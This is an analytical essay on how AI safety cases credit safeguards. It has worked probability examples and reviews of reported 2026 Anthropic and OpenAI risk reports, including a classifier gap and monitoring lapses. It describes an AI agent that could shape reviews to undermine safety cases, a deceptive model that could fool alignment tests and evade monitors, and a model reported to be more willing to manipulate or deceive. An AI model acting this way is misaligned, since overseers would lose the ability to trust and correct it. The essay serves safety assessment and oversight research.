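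Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the inability case for an imaginary robotics company that wanted the model to write its software, and found that the case depended on the existence and quality of oversight inside Google. A model that can't cause harm unnoticed while competent people are watching may be able to when nobody is. They conclude that the inability case was arguably a control case. Google's oversight doesn't come with the model, so the robotics company had to design its own controls and narrow the decision it was trying to justify.

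This matters for credit because deleting a safeguard from a safety case is supposed to remove only the routes that use it. Suppose the chatbot's developers had actually shown only that the model couldn't give enough help to build a weapon before the classifier noticed the conversation. Route A would then depend on the classifier too, and without the classifier, confidence in C could fall far below the 0.8 that route A seemed to guarantee.

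A reviewer can look for hidden reliance by imagining the safeguard switched off and rechecking every premise of the inability argument. For the Google DeepMind case, this would mean asking what the model could do if nobody reviewed its work. Clymer and colleagues' definition of inability already requires this, because it supposes every restriction has been removed.

The review by Barrett and colleagues also lists shared weaknesses within single branches of the argument. The tests of stealth and of situational awareness used the same basic method, so one flaw could undermine both. For example, a model that recognized the tests could change its behaviour on either. The argument for the company's new controls had a similar problem. It claimed that four properties together were enough, which assumed that no single failure could defeat all four. Barrett and colleagues rated both problems as serious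 objections and left them open.

### One shared assumption in the chatbot's case

Suppose both of the chatbot's routes depend on the assumption Z that the company's threat model is right, and Z has a probability of 0.95. If Z is false, the testers looked for the wrong knowledge in the model and sent the wrong requests to the classifier, so we count both routes as failed.

To change only the dependence between the routes, keep overall confidence in A at 0.8 and in K at 0.9. Since neither can hold without Z, confidence in them if Z is true must be higher:

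P(A | Z) = 0.8 / 0.95 ≈ 0.842

P(K | Z) = 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947

Suppose that A, S and K are independent once Z is known to be true, and that S doesn't depend on Z. The formula for C is then the old one with the new figures, multiplied by the probability of Z:

P(C) = 0.95 × [1 − (1 − 0.842) × (1 − P(S) × 0.947)]

| | Independent routes | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in C before the tests | 0.908 | 0.885 |
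| Confidence in C after the tests | 0.971 | 0.935 |
| Credit for the tests | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Proportional cut in doubt | 68% | 43% |
| Confidence in C with a perfect classifier | 0.98 | 0.942 |

The credit falls by about a fifth, but the doubt left after the tests more than doubles, from 0.029 to 0.065. Every premise has the same probability as before, so an assessor who reviewed them one at a time would notice no change. The result is still well above 0.855, the worst case under the Fréchet bounds.

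Evidence about the other premises can't bring doubt about C below 0.05, because both routes fail whenever Z is false. If the company requires 0.95 confidence for release, even a perfect classifier won't be enough. But if a review of the threat model raised confidence in Z from 0.95 to 0.99 and left the other figures in the formula unchanged, confidence in C would rise to 0.974, which is higher than any further testing of the classifier could raise it.

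The shared assumption also means an outside laboratory can no longer promise every client the same 68% cut in doubt. The cut here is 43%, and it would be even smaller for a client with a stronger inability argument, because doubt about Z would make up more of the total.

### Attackers look for shared weaknesses

An average correlation, like an average failure rate, can understate the risk when an attacker chooses the inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, inputs get past both safeguards 2% of the time on average, but 4% of the time when an attacker sends only hard ones.

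Two safeguards can fail together much more often under attack than in testing. Suppose one test request in 1,000 uses a disguise that always defeats both the classifier and the monitor, and on all other requests each safeguard independently misses one in ten. Both safeguards miss about 1.1% of the test requests, close to the 1.0% expected from multiplying their individual failure rates. A tester would probably conclude that the safeguards were independent, but an attacker who found the disguise would get past both every time.

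The models in the study by Nogueira and colleagues shared more failures on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, which is a small sign of this even without an attacker. Ghanem adds that an attacker can target whatever two AI systems have in common. For instance, slipping bad examples into widely used training data could weaken both systems at once.

Attackers don't always find the shared weakness, because it may take many attempts and the company may ban them first. A safeguard is also harder to study when attackers can't see its decisions than when they can see immediately that it has blocked a request. These defences can make a low average correlation more meaningful, but only if the company has tested them against people trying to get past all the layers.

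The AI system itself may be the attacker. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI agent inside a company could interfere with the safety case, for example by shaping reviews or by making the documents too complicated for the people who approve them to understand. This could undermine every route at once, including routes whose premises have nothing else in common.

### Measuring the dependence

Independence is fairly simple to measure for two safeguards. Testers send the same attacks to both and record which ones each safeguard misses. They then divide the share of attacks that both miss by the product of the two miss rates. Ghanem calls a figure of this kind the coincident-failure ratio. It is 1 if the safeguards fail independently, higher if they tend to fail together, and lower if each tends to catch what the other misses. If each safeguard misses one attack in ten, 1,000 varied attacks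 would usually be enough to distinguish a ratio of 1 (about ten joint misses) from a ratio of 2 (about twenty).

Testers should calculate the ratio separately for each kind of attack, since an average could hide one that defeats both safeguards. A separate run in which testers can adapt their attacks can also show whether the safeguards share a weakness and how long it takes to find, though it can't produce an average correlation.

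The method stops being practical when safeguards are very reliable. If two safeguards each missed one attack in 1,000 and were independent, both would miss the same attack one time in a million. To be 99% confident that the joint rate was that low, testers would need to run about 4.6 million attacks without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. This is one reason nuclear regulators limit what companies may claim for such systems.

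Routes are harder to measure than safeguards because each model gives only one result. With the chatbot's figures, both routes fail for 2.9% of models if they are independent and 6.5% with the shared assumption. Telling these rates apart would take a record of roughly 200 models for which assessors had judged both routes and later learned whether they were right, and nobody has such a record.

Developers could get some of the same information from an experiment with planted faults. They would secretly train harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge into some test models and attach classifiers with known gaps to others. One team would judge whether each model lacked the knowledge, and another would judge whether its classifier worked. In half the trials, both teams would use the same threat model. In the other half, each would write its own without seeing the other's. If the teams made mistakes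 on the same models equally often in both halves, sharing a threat model would do little harm, and 0.971 would be more reasonable for the chatbot. If sharing it doubled their joint mistakes, the company should use a figure closer to 0.935 and hold the release until someone has checked the threat model.

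## How published AI risk reports credit safeguards

Until someone runs such an experiment, outsiders have to judge real safety cases from what developers publish. They can remove one safeguard from the argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports suit this test because they cover the company's safeguards as well as its models, and because one safeguard turned out to have been missing from some traffic for eleven months. Most of the facts come from the developers, and outside reviewers have checked only some of them.

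### How Anthropic combined its safeguards

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible. For weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, it argued that even someone with full access would gain little. It couldn't rule out serious help from stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so it argued that its safeguards would stop anyone from getting that help.

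The chatbot in the running example has two routes to one conclusion about one model, whereas Anthropic had one route for each group of models and needed both for its overall conclusion. Without the classifiers, the argument about Sonnet 4 would be unchanged, but the argument about Opus 4.6 would fail. Anthropic implies this, since it expected a very significant threat without its safeguards. Most AI models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but widely known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) defeat those refusals.

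The control argument for the stronger models lists many protections, but few of them could replace another.

| Protection | What it does | How it combines with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | Needed for all ordinary users |
| Bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response | Find jailbreaks and fix them | Needed to keep the classifiers working, but block nothing themselves |
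| Access controls | Vet users who are exempt from the classifiers | Replace the classifiers for those users |
| Security for model weights | Stops attackers from stealing a model and running it without safeguards | Needed alongside everything else |
| Offline monitoring | Could reveal jailbreaks after someone has used them | A partial backup for the bug bounty and threat intelligence |

The classifiers and the access controls protect against different people, so the access controls are not a second layer behind the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions, not counting government users with security clearances. The conclusion depends on the classifiers stopping ordinary users, the vetting keeping attackers out of the exempt group, and the security preventing theft. If these were independent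 and an assessor were 95% confident in each, confidence that all three held would be only about 86%.

Offline monitoring was closer to a real alternative, because it could catch jailbreaks that the bounty hunters missed. But Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it, saying the results weren't actionable enough to prioritize it. An outsider should therefore give the monitoring little credit.

The whole control argument also depends on Anthropic's expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that worked briefly or made the model less competent would then be of limited use. Anthropic had earlier estimated that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February, it knew of no such jailbreak since the upgraded classifiers launched in May 2025, though it had been slower than it hoped to fix the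 ones its testers found privately. If a single session were enough to plan an attack, Anthropic would still expect the classifiers to reduce the risk, but with less confidence.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's February argument had a gap the company didn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic from contractors paid to talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its second risk report, in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

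The February argument covered ordinary users, who were behind the classifiers, and exempt users, whom Anthropic had vetted. These contractors were in neither group. The classifiers didn't apply to them, and outside vendors screened them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic says many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and it thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

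One setting, meant only for internal use, caused the whole problem. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so no review team ever saw those conversations or could use them to notice that the classifiers weren't working.

Some protection remained. The setting didn't change the models, so any training to refuse dangerous requests still applied, although Anthropic gives that training little weight in its argument. Vendor screening may have stopped some people. Anthropic points out that the conversations were mostly short, which matters if an attacker needs sustained help. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, and someone could spread a long project over many short conversations.

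The raw transcripts also survived, so Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same account.

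This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the gap to plan an attack. It is weaker for anyone who had a red-teaming job, because their dangerous requests would have looked like work. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 had about an 8% chance of including it. With ten such transcripts, the chance of including at least one rises to about 57%, but the reader would still have to tell a real attacker from a tester playing one. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could measure its miss rate by planting harmful conversations in the data and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

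Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. Even so, it raised its February rating from very low to low, and in August it rated the risk low but not negligible.

### One gap and the chance of others

The gap let some people use the models without the classifiers until Anthropic closed it. Its discovery also lowers confidence that there are no other gaps, because it showed that the company could overlook a large one for eleven months. Closing this gap doesn't restore that confidence, and Anthropic says it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

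The chatbot example can show how large the second effect might be. Before the discovery, an assessor has 0.9 confidence in K, the premise that the classifier's auxiliary assumptions hold. Suppose this comes from two possibilities. The assessor is 80% sure that the company checks its systems well, in which case there is a 5% chance of an undiscovered gap. If it checks them badly, the chance is 30%. The overall chance of a gap is

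0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1

Then someone finds a gap. That is much more likely at a company that checks badly, so the probability that this one checks well falls to 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. If further gaps are independent once the quality of checking is known, the chance of another is

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2

Confidence in K is therefore 0.8 even after the company fixes the known gap. Confidence in the chatbot's safety falls from 0.971 to 0.952. It would fall from 0.855 to 0.76 if the model were known to have the dangerous capability. More tests of the classifier can't restore this confidence, because nothing was wrong with the classifier.

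In February, Anthropic already had a check for missing classifiers. It sent identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud providers and made sure that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. It also periodically listed where its models were running. But the prompt test can find a missing classifier only on a route that somebody has listed, and Anthropic now says it hadn't considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

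Other incidents in 2026 were similar. A few contractors on the same feedback platforms obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included the powerful Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

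In each case, a protection was absent or misconfigured where people assumed it was working. An assessor who revised only their view of the classifiers' accuracy would miss most of the lessons of these incidents. The incidents also make it harder to treat the classifier gap as isolated bad luck, although Anthropic may look worse than companies that searched less hard because it looked for such failures and disclosed them.

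### The sabotage argument

Anthropic also assesses the risk that an AI model will sabotage the company, for example by altering the results of safety research. In February, Anthropic published a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the February risk report covers the same model and threat. It gives four main claims about the model:

- Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them make dangerous goals unlikely.
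- Anthropic's alignment assessment, its tests of the model's goals and behaviour, found no coherent dangerous goals.
- The model isn't able to undermine that assessment.
- It has limited ability to reason without showing its thoughts and to carry out long, complex tasks.

Internal monitoring and security come on top of these.

The first two claims support a trustworthiness route. The third is an auxiliary assumption of the second, because the assessment is weak evidence if the model can fake its results. The fourth supports an inability route, but it also strengthens the trustworthiness and control routes, because a model that can't plan without showing its reasoning will find it harder to fool the assessment or get past a monitor. If the fourth claim fails, all three routes get weaker.

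Anthropic's trustworthiness claim is also limited to the model not consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. Such evidence of occasional bad behaviour weakens the trustworthiness route without refuting it.

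Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a more formal version of the argument, with eight claims. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how it divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive (appearing across a broad range of situations), and unknown but limited to particular situations. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards don't prevent

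An outsider can estimate the risk without safeguards by setting the last factor, the probability that safeguards fail to mitigate the harm, to 1. Anthropic describes this factor in words, saying it thinks safeguards are "likely" to mitigate harm from the known and situation-specific kinds of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from the pervasive kind. If those words meant 80% and 60%, removing the safeguards would multiply the first two risks by five and the third by two and a half. That would significantly weaken the argument, but most of its strength comes from Anthropic's belief that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

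This calculation gives the safeguards the right credit only if the last factor is estimated for a world in which the misalignment exists. thezvi objects that pervasive misalignment would already have escaped detection, so safeguards probably wouldn't have stopped it. This is a good objection, because a monitor that catches 60% of ordinary bad behaviour could catch much less from a model that has deceived the company's alignment tests. Anthropic accepts part of the point, since it says many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

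Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from very low to low in August. It cited the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". As with the classifier gap, the company had become less sure of its own assessment. thezvi is inclined to call the risk medium.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Anthropic's internal monitors read both a model's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. Monitoring the reasoning works only if it shows what the model is really doing. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good may teach the model to write reassuring reasoning instead of accurate reasoning.

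Anthropic found that it had accidentally let its models' reasoning influence scores during training. It estimates that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi, the company believes the error substantially damaged the ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning. Anthropic had thought it had removed nearly all such errors and then found more, so a reviewer should be cautious about assuming the latest fix is complete.

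OpenAI reported a similar problem, though without the same explanation. The reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. In that situation, a developer can't assume that a monitor tested on an earlier model deserves the same credit on the new one. Suppose the classifier in the chatbot example is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and K includes the assumption that this reasoning is informative. With the same figures, if a new model lowers confidence in K from 0.9 to 0.6, confidence in C falls from 0.971 to 0.914, even though the monitor hasn't changed and nobody has found a fault in it.

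How much this matters to OpenAI depends on how its safety cases combine their parts. Its September proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. It makes sense to require a developer to document all three, but the conclusion may not need all three to work. Alignment training can support a trustworthiness route by itself. Containment and monitoring usually belong together in a control route, because an alarm is of little use if the agent can finish its attack before anyone responds. Strong containment could sometimes be enough without monitoring, but only for harms that require the agent to escape.

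If these are separate routes, OpenAI could lose much of its monitoring and still have an argument from alignment training. If all three are required, as they would be under the strict logical rule in Assurance 2.0, losing the monitoring leaves the conclusion unsupported until OpenAI repairs the case. Treating them as separate routes gives higher confidence, but it is safe only if the evidence for good alignment doesn't come from monitoring the model's reasoning. If it does, both routes weaken when that reasoning becomes harder to read. OpenAI should say which interpretation it intends before training starts, because it would be tempting to switch to the more generous one after a monitor fails.

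### As models become more capable

In February, Anthropic's argument about novel biological weapons relied on almost no safeguards. The company said the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't give enough help to either well-resourced experts or novices. The mitigation it listed was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. It hadn't yet extended its classifiers to cover this threat, partly because they could also block useful research.

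That argument has become harder to make. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping with known weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. By the August report, the company thought its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers. It still said they hadn't reached the threshold, but it had since changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" such attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

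The new threshold may be a better guide to when danger rises sharply. thezvi calls it a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. The inability argument still held after the change partly because it had to support a weaker claim. An outsider comparing the two reports should check the February and August evidence against the same threshold, because otherwise the change in definition will hide some of the loss of confidence.

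The remaining evidence of inability also relies heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR, in a review of the later Mythos 5.1, finds that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming exercises, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its judgement on novel weapons, and that it released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5.

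The safety case now depends more on those safeguards. If confidence that the chatbot lacks the dangerous capability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and everything else stays as it was after the tests, confidence in C falls from 0.971 to 0.913. But the classifier's contribution, measured by how much confidence in C drops without it, triples from 0.171 to 0.513. Doubt about undiscovered gaps also has three times the effect. Lowering K from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces confidence in C by 0.057 with the stronger model, compared with 0.019 with the weaker one. A company whose models are improving therefore has to check its routing more carefully with each improvement, even if it never changes the routing.

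Anthropic also has to recheck a classifier that it changes for other reasons. After releasing Fable 5, it retrained the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be misused. That check matters more than the old classifier's record. In February, it said it generally ran a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers.

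Anthropic's August case for low risk from automated AI research still relies mainly on its models being unable to replace its researchers. In *CoBench*, an internal test, models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the company is less sure of its rating because models now score too high on its best task-based tests for them to measure further progress. The planned safeguards, which include logging all critical AI development and using AI to check the logs, are unfinished. If the inability route fails before they are finished, there may be no complete control route to replace it.

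### What outside reviewers could check

An outside reviewer can test how far a report's conclusion follows from its claims, but needs access to the underlying evidence to test the claims themselves. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, wrote one review of the original February section on automated research and another that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private evidence METR received, including an internal review, some results from monitoring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and details of a staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. This access let METR judge some of Anthropic's reasons for itself.

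Its next review had less information because it relied solely on the internal version of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but they say Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any of their conclusions during its publication review. Their independence on those terms is valuable, but a review of this kind could not have found the classifier gap in February, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap and so hadn't included it in the text.

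Anthropic also asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review the August misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Its 24-minute review found the section candid overall but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported, because the argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data that had repeatedly failed. Access to internal records can expose false auxiliary assumptions like this one. But a Claude model may share blind spots with the Claude models it is assessing, which the review acknowledged by declaring a conflict of interest, so it can't replace an outside reviewer with similar access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the reports but hadn't requested one for this report.

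After the summer's incidents, Anthropic expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Outsiders can't yet quantify either improvement.

### What an outsider would need to recompute the case

To remove one safeguard and recalculate the risk, an outsider would need the developer to disclose:

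- **The routes.** Which premises each argument needs, which safeguards each premise relies on, and which parts can replace one another. One of the eight ways of misusing the stronger models in the February report is redacted entirely, so a reader can't tell which safeguards it would defeat.
- **Every way of reaching a model.** This includes contractors, staff, exempt customers and outside testers, with the approximate number of people in each group and the protections that apply to them.
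- **Results with safeguards on and off.** The developer should test combinations that might overlap or depend on each other, and say how attackers adapted.
- **The model and safeguard versions behind each result.** In February, for example, Anthropic's weapons-planning trial for its stronger models used Opus 4, because it hadn't repeated the trial with Opus 4.6. Participants using Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.
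- **Numbers or ranges behind words such as "low" and "likely".** Without these, a safeguard could disappear and leave the published rating unchanged, and nobody outside could tell whether the rating should have moved.
- **How the developer looks for gaps.** It should say how long past gaps stayed open, how it found them, and what share of deliberately planted gaps its checks detect.

Publishing some of this would help attackers, especially a list of the least protected routes. A developer could give those details to an outside reviewer in confidence and let the reviewer publish only what the rating would be without each safeguard. Anthropic has already shared redacted passages with METR, so this would extend an existing practice.
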